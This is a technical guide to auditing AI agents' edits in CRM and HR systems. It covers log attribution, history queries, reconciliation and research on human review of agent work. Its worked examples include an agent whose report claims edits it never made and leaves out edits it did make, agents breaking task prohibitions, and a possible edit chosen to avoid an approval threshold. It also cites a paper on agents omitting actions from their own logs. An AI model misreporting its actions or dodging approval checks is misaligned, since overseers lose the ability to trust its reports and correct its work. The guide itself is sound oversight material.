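Another ServiceNow customer could read the name in the activity log but thought it was the wrong one. Employees had used a chatbot topic to check and update their support tickets, and ServiceNow told the customer to move to an AI agent that does the same job. *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it instead* (2026) describes how the log then showed "AI" as the author of a comment, where it had previously named the person who added it. A reply argued that "AI" was correct because the agent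 had performed the update itself and had not impersonated anyone.

The customer's argument is strong when the person supplied the words. If an employee tells the agent to add "The printer on the second floor is jammed again", the comment is hers, and the technician who reads it needs to know whom to ask about it. Some businesses want a person's name even when no person was involved. In a 2021 question, *How to display last updated non system operator name for a case*, someone at UnitedHealth Group wanted a case to show the last human who had changed it, even if a background job had changed it since.

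The reply is more convincing when the agent chose the value. Nobody told the agent to enter 52,000 in Northfield's record. It took the figure from the wrong customer's call notes. If the entry shows the manager's name, a colleague will reasonably assume the manager read the notes and chose that amount, and may not check it.

The same problem has come up among people who share accounts. In *Bring back the feature that shows when someone signed in as you* (2024), users of Adobe's Workfront, a project management product, asked for the return of a feature that showed when one administrator had signed in as another. The old entries said that "Bob" did something on behalf of "Priti". Without them, one administrator's mistakes looked like another's, and people on holiday appeared to have been working.

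Recording both names is better because readers can then judge who was responsible for what. If a system has room for only one, the agent's name is usually safer for checking edits, because the manager's name alone gives readers no reason to suspect that an agent was involved. Readers who see the agent's name know to ask who invoked it, and can check the agent's own log if it still exists.

Recording the edits under the manager's name is fairer if the manager saw the old and new values and approved each change, as Coworker's confirmation step allows. But one command could update six fields on each of 15 opportunities, which makes 90 changes to approve, and a manager who confirms them all at once may have read very few.

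### Changes that automations make in response

When an agent's edit triggers an automation, the system also has to record a name for the resulting change. Systems differ in whose name they use, and a vendor may change its practice. Skedulo, which makes scheduling software, gave the example of a scheduler called John who assigns somebody to a job, after which the system automatically updates the job's status. The job's last-modified field used to show "System User". Skedulo announced a release in which the field would show John instead, and warned customers to adjust any program that searched for "System User".

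Naming John makes it easier to see what started the chain of changes, but harder to tell his own edits from the system's. If an agent were working through John's account, its edits, his edits and the automation's edits would all appear under his name.

An automation can also record the person's name on only some of its edits. In *Can I manually set ModifiedBy in my cloud flow*, a Microsoft customer described a flow that impersonates the current user, so that the records it updates show that user's name. The flow then starts a second flow, which doesn't inherit the impersonation, so the records it updates show a service account instead. If a sales manager started an agent built this way, a filter on the manager's name would find only some of the changes from that run.

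When someone merges two account records in Dynamics 365, that person's name appears under Modified By on every note linked to the accounts. Microsoft says this is by design and that the earlier names can't be restored, although Created By still shows who wrote each note. An agent that merges duplicate accounts could therefore appear to have edited years of colleagues' notes. The field history can't show who edited them, because Dataverse doesn't support auditing of Annotation, the table that holds notes.

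### Why "last updated by" misleads

Most business records have a field called Last Modified By, Last Updated By or something similar. It is quicker to read than a field history but much less reliable, because it holds one name for the whole record and each save overwrites that name. If the agent changes Northfield's amount at 10:14 and a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in Next Step at 10:40, the field shows only the colleague's name.

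HR departments had trouble with such fields before agents arrived. In *Employment history shows incorrect update on Last Updated By field*, an Oracle customer described an employee whom HR promoted in 2024 and who resigned in 2025. After the resignation, the system listed the employee as the last person to update the promotion. The customer pointed out that employees can't promote themselves. A plausible explanation is that entering the resignation also changed the promotion's dated row, perhaps by giving it an end date. If so, an agent that processes resignations could leave its name on promotions, pay rises and transfers it had no part in deciding.

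In SAP SuccessFactors, one user can act as a proxy for another. SAP's *Is it possible to see if a modification was done by a proxying user* gives an example in which user A, acting as a proxy for user B, changes user C's job title. A program that then queries the record finds B in `lastModifiedBy`, and only a separate tool, Change Audit, shows that A made the change. A company that checks an agent's HR edits through the API would therefore see the wrong user for any edit made by proxy.

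Oracle's older CRM can list someone as having modified a record when they only opened it. Oracle's *About the Information in Modified Fields on Records* explains how this can happen after a user deletes a contact's primary account. The system later removes the link between the account and the contact. When anyone next opens the contact, the system picks a new primary account and puts that person's name in Modified By. An agent that only reads contacts to prepare a report could therefore appear to have modified some of them.

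Oracle recommends the audit trail over the Modified By field for tracking users' changes, and the same advice applies to other products. But field histories also have faults. SAP's *After 2H 2025* acknowledged missing and incorrect names in the history of SuccessFactors permission roles after a release in late 2025.

### Testing one edit before relying on the actor

Documentation, forum answers and actual behaviour don't always agree, so it is worth having the agent make one edit on a test record and reading the entry. This takes a few minutes:

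1. Create a test record and change a tracked field by hand. Read the entry and note the actor, the change source and any second name.
2. Have the agent change the same field to a different value. Start it in the way that real runs will start, because a test from a practice screen may show the tester's name, as it does in SAP.
3. Open the new entry with the account that the reviewer will use. If it isn't there yet, wait, since some systems write entries late.
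4. Ask a colleague to invoke the agent for another edit, and compare the actors. If real runs will start on a schedule, test one of those as well.
5. If an automation reacts to the field, check whose name is on the change it made.

The comparison with the manual edit matters most:

| Entry for the agent's edit | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| Identical to the manual entry, apart from value and time | Don't rely on the actor. Set up an agent account, or have the invoking user make no edits during the run |
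| The user's name with an agent label | Use the label to separate the two |
| The agent's name alone | Keep a separate note of who starts each run |
| An identifier, "null" or "guest" | Trace it to an account before the agent edits real records |
| The person who set up the connection | Change the connection's account |

An administrator should save a dated copy of the entries and repeat the test after each upgrade or change to the agent's settings. The customer whose work notes went from "AI" to "null" would have gotten different results from the same test, and a reviewer who searched only for "AI" would have missed the later edits.

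## Collecting one agent task's edits from the histories of many records

Record systems keep a separate history for each record, so Northfield's changes are on Northfield's page and the next customer's are on another. The sales manager who asked an agent to update 40 opportunities wants to see every edit from that run, but the edits are spread across 40 separate lists.

Opening the 40 pages one by one is slow, and the manager would miss an edit to a forty-first opportunity, one of the worst mistakes, because they have no reason to open that page. The search has to cover every edit made by the account the agent used during the run, rather than only the records the agent was supposed to edit.

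### From scattered entries to one list

The work has four steps:

1. Fix the start and end of the run.
2. Query the history for every entry by the agent's account between those times.
3. Group the entries by record.
4. For each field, keep the first old value and the last new value.

The times should come from the software that ran the agent or from the person who started it, because those in the agent's closing summary may be wrong. If the two systems' clocks might differ, the manager can change a field on a test record just before and just after the run. The two history entries mark the limits of the run by the record system's clock.

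Suppose the run lasted from 10:05 to 10:20 in London on 30 June, and the agent had its own account. London is an hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in June, and this Salesforce query uses UTC:

```
SELECT OpportunityId, Field, OldValue, NewValue, CreatedDate
FROM OpportunityFieldHistory
WHERE CreatedById = 'ID_OF_AGENT_ACCOUNT'
  AND CreatedDate >= 2026-06-30T09:05:00Z
  AND CreatedDate <= 2026-06-30T09:20:00Z
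ORDER BY OpportunityId, Field, CreatedDate
```

CreatedById is the user account that made the change, and CreatedDate is when it was made. CData's *AccountHistory* describes the same two fields in the history of account records. The last line of the query puts the rows for each opportunity together and sorts each field's rows by time. Salesforce lets a query sort by old and new values but not filter on them, so the manager has to download the results and search them to find every amount that the agent set to 52,000.

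The query covers only opportunities. Salesforce keeps a separate history for each record type, so someone has to repeat the query for every type the agent can edit. Task history is harder to collect, because only administrators with permission to modify all data can get it through the API, and Salesforce warns that changes can take a few minutes to appear there. Salesforce's *SOQL with FieldHistoryArchive* gives a sample query that finds archived entries by record type and date, across many records.

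Gaps in the numbering of the rows are not a sign of missing entries, since Salesforce says they can occur even when it has recorded every tracked change. A break between values is more informative. Each row's old value should equal the new value of the row before it, as it doesn't here:

| Time | Actor | Old amount | New amount | Does the query return it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:08 | Agent | 20,000 | 22,000 | Yes |
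| 10:11 | A colleague | 22,000 | 23,000 | No |
| 10:14 | Agent | 23,000 | 25,000 | Yes |

Step 4 would reduce this field's history to 20,000 and 25,000 and attribute the colleague's change to the agent as well. The jump from 22,000 to 23,000 shows that a row is missing from the results. A second query for the same records, without the condition on the account, will find it. Comparing values also helps when two rows have the same time, because Salesforce records times to the second and doesn't guarantee the order of changes within the same second.

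### Doing it in HubSpot without a query

If the company uses HubSpot, someone without query access can export the history of one property across all records, so the six fields in the example require six exports. Each file should include the source information, an option in the export window that adds the user or tool behind each value.

In the exported file, a record's values run from left to right, newest first, with times in UTC. HubSpot's instructions for restoring values after a mistake say to filter the column of most recent values by the date of the wrong change. That filter can miss an agent's edit if someone has changed the value since. If the agent ran on 30 June and a colleague changed Northfield's amount on 1 July, the newest value has the later date, and a filter for 30 June removes Northfield from the list. The reviewer should look for the time of the run in every date column.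 The value from before the agent's edit is in the next value column to the right, unless the revision cap has pushed it out.

The reviewer can then copy the matching values into one sheet, with columns for record, property, old value, new value, time and source, and sort it by record. To follow up a single record, opening the history panel on its page is quicker. HubSpot lets users filter this panel by property, source or date.

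For some custom objects, Salesforce has a report that groups or filters field history by field, user or time. An administrator can check whether a similar report is available for the type of record the agent edited.

### When account and time are not enough

The query finds the right entries only if the agent was the sole user of its account during the run. If the agent used the sales manager's account, the query also returns the three opportunities that the manager corrected by hand, for a total of 43 records. If the entries have no label, the agent trace is the best way to separate the agent's edits from the manager's.

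Overlapping runs cause the same problem even when the agent has its own account. Suppose a second manager starts the same agent at 10:12 to update another 25 opportunities. Both runs then write under one name until 10:20. If no opportunity is on both lists, the reviewer can sort most entries by record, but an edit to an opportunity on neither list could have come from either run. The simplest fix is to make the second run wait or give it a different agent account.

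The third difficulty is that automations make further edits in response to the agent's. When the agent changes a close date, a flow may change a linked deal in the same second, perhaps under the agent's name. A nightly job may react eight hours later under a service account, so a query limited to the agent's account and the time of the task will miss that entry. The reviewer can run a second query on the affected records that covers all accounts and extends to the next morning. Its results will include colleagues' ordinary work, so they belong on a separate list of possible consequences.

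Salesforce's Change Data Capture, which notifies other programs of changes, offers a better way to connect an edit with the changes it triggered. Each notice includes a transaction key, which identifies all the changes made in the same transaction, according to Salesforce's *ChangeEventHeader Fields*. Another field can identify the connected app if the app supplied its identifier, which would separate an agent's edits from the manager's even on a shared account.

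Some large text values arrive as a "unified diff", which normally shows both removed and added lines. A company that stored these notices might be able to recover the sentence that an agent dropped from Description, even though field history can't show it. This is worth testing on one record first, since the page describes a preview release.

A transaction key identifies one save and its immediate effects, and a run of 40 updates may involve 40 transactions or more. Counting notices can undercount the changed records, because Salesforce sends a single notice with several record identifiers when one transaction makes the same change to several records within a second. Processity, an add-on for Salesforce, groups changes on screen in a similar way, and a user can expand one change to see everything that happened with it.

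### Changes that cancel out

Keeping only the first old value and the last new value makes the list much shorter, but it omits the values in between. Suppose the agent moved one opportunity's Stage from Proposal to Negotiation at 10:09 and back to Proposal at 10:10. The history has two entries, but after step 4 the field has Proposal as both its old and new value.

A reviewer checking only whether today's values are right can skip this field, but other people and programs may have acted on the temporary value. In that minute a flow could have emailed the customer a draft contract, and moving the stage back doesn't recall the email. If the agent had restored the value a day later, the wrong stage might have been in a sales forecast that morning. On a patient's chart, if the allergy field wrongly reads "none known" for a few minutes, a doctor could prescribe penicillin in that time.

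Reversals can also point to a fault in the agent. A single reversal may be a sensible correction, but twenty in a run suggest that the agent and an automation are undoing each other's edits, or that the agent is confusing two records. The reviewer should keep the full list of entries beside the reduced list and mark every field that has more than one entry.

### Reconciling the agent's report with the history

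Once the entries are in one list, the reviewer can reconcile them with the agent's report by looking for each reported edit in the history and each recorded edit in the report. The report has to list edits by record, because the reviewer can't match "updated 40 opportunities" to individual entries. If the agent produced only a summary, the reviewer can use the update requests in its trace instead.

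Suppose the agent reports 40 changed opportunities and the history shows 42:

| Group | Opportunities | In the agent's report | In the field history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Reported only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 40 | 42 |

There are four mismatches, but someone who compared only the totals would look for two extra opportunities, because the missing entry offsets one of the unreported edits. If there were just one missing entry and one unreported edit, the totals would be equal and that person would notice neither.

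The reported edit to an opportunity called Aldermoor has no history entry. Any of the causes given earlier could explain this, such as a rejected save, an unchanged value or an untracked field. Or the agent may have written to the wrong record.

The record's Last Modified By field can hint at whether an edit was saved. *Flow in System Mode?*, a post on a Salesforce forum, describes an automation whose change put the user's name in that field but left the field history blank. If Aldermoor was last modified during the run, it is more likely that the edit was saved without a history entry than that the save was rejected.

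The three unreported edits are to Brightwell, Corran and Dunmore. The agent may have made them and left them out of its report. The CRM may have returned an error after saving the change, leading the agent to report a failure. An automation may have made them under the agent's name, or another run or a person may have used the account.

### Settling the mismatches with a snapshot comparison

A snapshot comparison finds changes by comparing copies of the records from before and after the run. It doesn't rely on the agent's report or the field history, so it can help show which is right when they disagree. The copies must include every opportunity the agent can edit, or they would leave out Brightwell, Corran and Dunmore.

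| Opportunity | Agent's report | Field history | Snapshots before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor | Amount set to 34,000 | No entry | 31,000 and 31,000 |
| Brightwell | Nothing | Amount from 27,500 to 34,000 | 27,500 and 34,000 |
| Corran | Nothing | Close Date from 1 to 15 September | 1 September and 15 September |
| Dunmore | Nothing | Stage from Proposal to Negotiation, then back | Proposal and Proposal |

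Aldermoor's amount didn't change, so the agent's report is wrong and the history probably isn't missing anything. Brightwell's new amount is the one the agent claimed to have given Aldermoor, so the agent most likely put the right figure in the wrong record. That mistake would account for two of the four mismatches, and the trace could confirm it if the request contains Brightwell's identifier.

The snapshots show that Corran's date changed, but not who changed it. If the history entry's timestamp matches, to the second, that of the agent's edit to a linked deal, a flow that copies dates between the two is a likely cause. Dunmore's stage changed and changed back, so comparing snapshots finds nothing, and only the history shows that the agent edited the record.

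If Aldermoor's amount had been 31,000 before and 34,000 after, the agent's report would probably have been right and the history incomplete. The reviewer would then have had to doubt the history of the other opportunities too.

The 39 matches need checking as well, because a match means only that the agent reported an edit and the system recorded it. Northfield is one of the matches. The agent's report and the field history both give its amount as 52,000, which is the other customer's figure. Reconciliation finds edits that are missing from either the report or the history. It can't find a wrong value that appears in both, so someone still has to compare the amounts with the call notes.

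### Why an agent's own log can't prove that it is complete

Companies still need to collect edits from the record histories when an agent's supplier says that it logs every action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can confirm such a claim from the agent's log alone, because an agent that takes actions A and B and logs both produces the same log as one that takes A, B and C but leaves out C. The claim is true of the first agent and false of the second, and someone who reads only the log can't tell which of them produced it.

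Signatures and hash chains can reveal that someone altered a log entry, but they can't reveal an action the agent never logged. Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain on the log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Zhao therefore requires a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must pass through, with each record checked against the other. In one of the paper's constructed cases, a signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. A person may have used that account, so Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" and doesn't blame the agent. The three opportunities missing from the agent's report would be equally uncertain if the agent had used the manager's account.

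A single edit to Brightwell that the agent made but did not report disproves the claim that it reported all its edits. Confirming the claim requires a second record that would have shown any unreported edit.

Zhao assumes in the proofs that an agent may leave out actions but never logs one it didn't take. A language model's summary can report actions the model never took, as the supposed edit to Aldermoor shows. In practice, the required check in both directions covers this, because it tests whether reported actions happened as well as whether the list is complete.

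A field history meets part of Zhao's requirement. The record system writes it, and an agent can't alter it if its account has no right to delete history or change the tracking settings. But it misses many actions, including edits to untracked fields and anything the agent does outside the CRM. It can support a narrow claim, such as that the agent reported every change it made to Stage, Close Date and Amount on opportunities between 10:05 and 10:20. Zhao advises settling the claim's scope, the records to use, who writes them and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise a reviewer who finds an entry that contradicts the claim could narrow the claim to exclude it.

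### Covering an edit and recording enough to reconstruct it

A complete list of actions can still be of little use. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits what it asked for and what came back. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct it. They propose two measures:

- **Action coverage rate** is the number of relevant actions that appear in the record, divided by the number that took place.
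- **Record fidelity** is the average share of the necessary details that the record keeps, counting only the actions that appear in it.

With the tracking described earlier, the histories of the forty opportunities kept all six parts of an entry for 120 of the 240 changes, four parts for 80 and nothing for 40.

Coverage = 200 ÷ 240 = 0.83

Fidelity = (120 × 6/6 + 80 × 4/6) ÷ 200 = 0.87

The second figure, fidelity, looks better than it should because it gives the time of an edit the same weight as the value. If only the old and new values count as necessary, fidelity falls to 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60. Tracking the Next Step field as well would raise coverage to 1.

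Coverage also depends on which actions count as relevant. Nian and colleagues include database queries, file operations and approvals as well as edits. If the agent opened 40 sets of call notes and the reviewer counts those too, coverage drops to 200 ÷ 280, or 0.71. No tracking setting will raise it to 1, because field history doesn't record reading. The paper gives no guidance on how high either figure should be. The figures are most useful for comparing two set-ups or finding which fields lower a figure.

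### What the collected entries leave out

The entries leave out the agent's reasons and sources, and the trace doesn't always include them. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it depended on. If the agent opened two customers' notes before writing 52,000, the reviewer may have to infer which customer's notes the figure came from.

Failed edits leave no entries either. Suppose the company requires approval for any amount above 60,000. The agent tries to change an amount from 48,000 to 62,000, the CRM rejects it, and the agent then saves 59,900. The history shows only the change from 48,000 to 59,900, which looks like an ordinary edit. A reviewer who also saw the rejected attempt would ask whether the agent had chosen 59,900 to avoid needing approval.

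The field history also doesn't record what the agent did in other systems. The agent may have emailed Northfield a quote for 52,000 or posted the figure in the sales team's chat. Correcting the amount in the CRM won't correct either message, and the reviewer needs the mail server's log or the trace to find out about them.

### Linking entries to a trace with a run identifier

A run identifier is a code the software gives to one agent run. If the same code appeared in the history entries and the trace, a reviewer could go straight from Northfield's amount to the steps that produced it, and could tell overlapping runs apart.

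Salesforce's newer tracing provides half of this. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) describes how each service that takes part in an agent's action writes a span, a record of one step with its duration and whether it succeeded. Each span also stores the identifier of the step that called it, so a program can arrange the spans as a tree, from the user's request down to a database operation. All the spans of one interaction have the same trace identifier. Salesforce's separate session tracing, which records the conversation, also uses that identifier, so a reviewer can connect what the manager asked with what the software did. Both kinds of tracing must be turned on before the run.

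In one of Scott's examples, an agent's action fails even though the flow it called ran without an error. The span for the database step has "createrecord" in its name, but its details show that the step searched for an account and found none. Field history would contain nothing about this attempt. A reviewer who compares the trace with field history and counts spans by name would include a new record that never existed, so the reviewer should read the type of operation and the number of rows affected.

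Salesforce's description of its history rows lists no column for a trace identifier, so a reviewer has to match entries to spans by record type and time. This works for a single edit but is unreliable when an agent updates several opportunities in the same second.

A company can add the link itself. An administrator creates a short text field on the opportunity, called Agent Run for instance, and tracks it. Whenever the agent saves an opportunity, the software around the model writes the trace identifier into that field in the same save:

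| Time | Field | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:22 | Agent Run | R-0611-1 | R-0630-1 |
| 10:14:22 | Amount | 48,000 | 52,000 |
| 10:14:22 | Stage | Proposal | Negotiation |

The codes here are shortened. The number at the end of each counts the agent's saves to that record during the run. Without it, a second save would write the same identifier, and because the value wouldn't change, the history would have no new Agent Run entry beside the later edits. If a colleague changes the amount by hand at 10:40, that edit has no Agent Run entry beside it, which helps to separate people's edits from the agent's when they share an account.

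The extra field takes up one of the 20 tracked fields, and it doesn't mark changes that automations make to other records. Because Salesforce can't filter on new values, the reviewer has to query all the Agent Run entries for the day and then pick out those with the right code. The software should supply the code without involving the language model, because a model that can put Aldermoor's amount in Brightwell's record can also copy the wrong code.

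## Whether people find errors by reading change histories

After an agent's edits are collected in one list, someone still has to read it and spot the errors. There appears to be no published experiment in which people checked an AI agent's record edits with a field history, so nobody knows what share of wrong values a sales manager would catch that way. The closest evidence comes from people who checked agents' logs and results, from clinical trials, and from hospitals, where researchers have compared logs with observed work.

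### Experiments in which people checked an agent's work

The closest experiment is in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its 20 participants, who all used AI agents at least weekly, watched replays of finished agent runs and judged whether the agent had done the job. Every run contained an error. In half of the 46 sessions, participants had only the chat, which showed the request, the agent's progress and its output. In the other half, they could also open a workflow view, a diagram of the agent's steps with each step's inputs and outputs.

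| What went wrong | Sessions that caught it, chat only | Sessions that caught it, with the workflow view |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a job applicant's fictional location as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The request mixed up two groups of articles, so each went to the wrong place | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request omitted a step, so a third sheet received nothing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added customer reviews to a sheet without filtering out those already there | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
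| All four | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The customer review error most resembles a bad CRM edit, because the agent wrote rows that nobody wanted. Participants caught it in only 2 of 11 sessions. A history of the sheet might have helped, because a reader who knew that five reviews were new would have wondered why the agent had added twelve rows. A history would have helped little with the job applicant, because an entry marking him as suitable looks the same whether or not his home town exists.

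Participants who looked only at the output caught the error in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared one source with another, such as the request with the output, caught it in 17 of 23. The method seems to have mattered a great deal, but participants chose their own, so part of the difference may be that more careful people chose to compare sources. One participant who missed the error with the job applicant had counted three CVs and three rows, seen one marked as a fit, and assumed the task was done. A sales manager who only counts 40 opportunities and 240 entries is checking in the same way.

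The experiment didn't measure how often people reject correct work, because every run was faulty. A participant who distrusted everything would have got full marks. The second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) included some correct answers. Its 12 participants judged answers from a web-browsing agent with the help of one of three kinds of summary. They were right about 33 of 36 correct answers but only 36 of 69 wrong ones. They recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 15 of 23 with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

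In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface built on the checklist. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one using the older interface. A tidier list of an agent's edits could likewise let a manager finish checking sooner and feel more confident without catching more errors.

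The first of the three studies gives a little evidence in favour of field histories. An agent ordering a pizza logged that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A change history written by the shop's own system would not have listed the third item.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to check less thoroughly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews, and a study of four software engineers whose attention fell as a task went on. People do know the risk, however. Of the 16 participants in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69 per cent said they double-check AI calculations by hand, and 75 per cent worried about missing errors they would have caught when working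 manually.

A sales manager could do better or worse than these participants. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a list of old and new values, which is shorter and plainer than an agent's log. The manager also knows the customers, and an HR officer may know that a certain employee works part-time. But participants judged one task at a time, and in the second web study they spent between six and a half and nine minutes on each answer, including time spent explaining it. At that pace, 40 opportunities would take more than four hours, and few managers would read the last ten as carefully as the first ten.

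### Audit trail review in clinical trials

Organisations that run clinical trials began reviewing change histories before AI agents existed. *Audit Trail Review* (2021), a position paper from two industry bodies, the eClinical Forum and the Society for Clinical Data Management, recommends routine but selective review. It describes 20 uses for such review, each tied to a risk, and advises teams to look for trends and outliers with charts and exception reports, because the trails are very large and much of their content is noise. It also describes the industry as just starting to review them routinely. Nobody seems to have published what share of the entries reviewers read, how many errors they found or how many hours it took.

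Inspectors' reports mostly concern audit trails that are missing or unusable. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* lists audit trails and their review among the areas where inspectors found failings. According to *Is the Audit Trail Review required for Electronic Health Records?*, UK inspectors have issued major findings where a health record system had no audit trail or had one they couldn't open. FDAnews' *MHRA Flags Data Integrity, Recordkeeping in New GCP Inspection Report* mentions a trail without the necessary time stamps. These failings would stop anyone from checking the data, but they don't show that a reader would have found errors in a complete trail.

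Looking for patterns across many entries is more promising. *Leveraging Audit Trails to Monitor Clinical Study Risk* (2019), an article from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, reports that statistical checks on trial data have exposed faulty measuring devices, sloppy work and fabricated patient data that traditional reviews had missed. It proposes using audit trail data as well.

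A sales manager can use this method without any statistics. Sorting the 40 new close dates would show whether the agent gave a dozen deals the same date, perhaps because it used a default when the call notes didn't mention one. Someone who opens one opportunity at a time would probably miss this. But patterns are much harder to spot in 240 changes than in the data from a large trial, and an HR officer checking one employee's new salary has no pattern to look for.

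Auditors have traditionally looked for individual wrong values by checking the data against its sources. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* explains that in paper-based trials they compare the database with the paper forms and calculate an error rate from the differences. In one inspection quoted in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, some reported data appeared in none of the source documents.

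This kind of checking is slow. In *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality*, visiting auditors spent an average of two and a half days at each HIV clinic and checked 40 or 50 patients' records. If they worked eight-hour days, that is 24 to 30 minutes per record. Checking a CRM opportunity with six changed fields should take a few minutes at most if the call notes are easy to find.

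### How well hospital logs match what people did

Comparisons between hospital logs and observed work test whether the log is accurate, not whether people find errors by reading it. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers timed 101 patient visits. For check-in and for staff logging in and out, the log's times differed from the observers' by a minute or less on average. The published comparison has no figure for when the doctor entered the room, which is not an action in the software.

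*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reviewed 102 studies and counted the limitations their authors reported. In 22 studies, the authors warned that the logs leave out what happens away from the record system. In 17, they argued that current measures may understate how much people use the system, and in 13, that the logs may lack the detail needed to follow complex work. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* adds that clinicians and researchers have to interpret the entries and check that their conclusions match real behaviour.

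The log itself may also be of poor quality. *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* covers seven trails, which researchers requested from hospitals in 2011. Each had between 13 and 69 data fields, but only three had all four fields the researchers considered essential, and none was satisfactory. Hospital software has changed since then, so the figures are mainly useful as a warning that a log with many fields can still lack essential ones.

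The timing result is reassuring for someone reading CRM or HR entries, because matching entries to an agent run depends on accurate times. The studies didn't test whether the logged values were right. The gaps in the histories matter more than the timing. An HR officer can see the minute at which an agent's account cut an employee's weekly hours from 40 to 32, but not the conversation in which the employee agreed to the change or refused it.

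### How many wrong edits there are to find

Current tests suggest that AI agents make enough mistakes for their edits to be worth reading. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce benchmark, tested sixteen AI systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business. To pass a task, a system had to meet every condition set for it, which could cover its actions, their order, its reply and the final state of the records. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 83.6 per cent, and the two weakest passed 64.3 per cent.

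Results varied a lot between areas:

| Area | Tasks | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 125 | 32.0% | 68.0% |
| IT service desk | 66 | 69.7% | 95.5% |
| Sales | 18 | 66.7% | 100% |

A failed task isn't always a wrong edit, since a system can fail on the wording of its reply alone. For four of the systems, Banerjee and colleagues worked out how many tasks would have passed if only the reply had been judged. The pass rate would have been 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher, so in roughly one task in nine, the agent's reply was acceptable but something else about its work was not. A manager who reads only the reply would miss those cases.

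Unrequested changes were less common than unfinished work. In 165 of the tasks, the conditions prohibited something, such as calling a particular tool or altering a protected record. The sixteen systems made 2,640 attempts at these tasks. Of those, 232 (8.8 per cent) broke a prohibition, and another 644 broke none but failed some other requirement. The count of 232 overstates the number of bad writes on those tasks, because trying a forbidden action counts as a violation even if the software blocks it.

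In one of the benchmark's examples, an agent charged a customer twice for the same $15.50 purchase. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed their checks. Only the check on the final records caught the mistake, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. A field history of the balance would probably have shown two increases of 155 points instead of one.

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds of testing, but the results of 30 tasks changed between those rounds. A manager who found last quarter's update correct therefore has limited grounds for not checking this quarter's.

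Other benchmarks also score what the agent did to the data. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) uses a separate set of 97 tasks, confusingly called CRMAgentBench, which checks the records an agent wrote as well as its final message. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the database after each of 507 business tasks with a correct version, field by field. It also looks for extra effects, such as duplicate records and changes to unrelated records. This is close to comparing snapshots using an answer key, which a sales manager doesn't have. A test that inspects only the end state also can't show whether a person reading the history would have spotted the error.

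These rates are only a rough guide because CRM-Agent-Bench uses invented records, has a language model play the customer, and tests conversations rather than updates to forty records at once. HR isn't one of its nine areas, although the onboarding tasks, on which the systems averaged 90 per cent, may be similar to HR work.

### Errors that show in a history and errors that do not

Some wrong edits look wrong as soon as someone reads the entry. Others look normal until the reader compares them with another document, and some mistakes produce no entry:

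| Mistake | What the history contains | What a reader needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a digit to an amount | 48,000 to 520,000 | The entry alone |
| The agent sets an open deal's close date to last year | A date in the past | The entry alone |
| The agent deducts the same day's leave twice | Two equal deductions, a moment apart | Both entries, in order |
| The agent edits an opportunity that nobody mentioned | A normal entry on the wrong record | The list of records in the request |
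| The agent puts another customer's price in Northfield's record | 48,000 to 52,000 | Northfield's call notes |
| A customer postpones, and the agent leaves the close date as it was | No entry | The call notes |
| The agent records a promotion but not the pay rise that goes with it | A new job title only | The promotion letter |

A program can find the first three kinds without a person's help. It could flag any amount that changes by more than half, any open deal with a close date in the past, and any pair of identical deductions within an hour. A manager scanning 240 lines for something odd can get tired, so rules like these are a better use of the history.

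An edit to the wrong record is easy to find only if the task didn't include that record. If the agent was supposed to update two opportunities and swaps their amounts, both opportunities are on the list of requested records, and both new values may be believable.

Omissions could be the largest group of errors. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the most common reason for failure, for all sixteen systems, was a mismatch between the actions a task required and those the agent carried out. Some of the required actions may only have been lookups, but a missed update leaves the field history unchanged. Findings from trials of medical treatments are similar. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* reports 758 audit findings about patients' treatment. In just over half of them, staff had either ignored a rule for changing the treatment (227) or failed to take, or taken late,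 the measurement that would have shown the need for a change (166). The auditors found these errors because they knew what staff should have done.

A sales manager can do the same by listing a few changes expected from the call notes before opening the history. If the notes for ten customers imply four new close dates and the history has three, one is missing. Participants in the experiment by Wu and colleagues did well on the most similar error, a sheet that received nothing, probably because they knew from the instructions to expect three sheets.

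### Routine review or investigation

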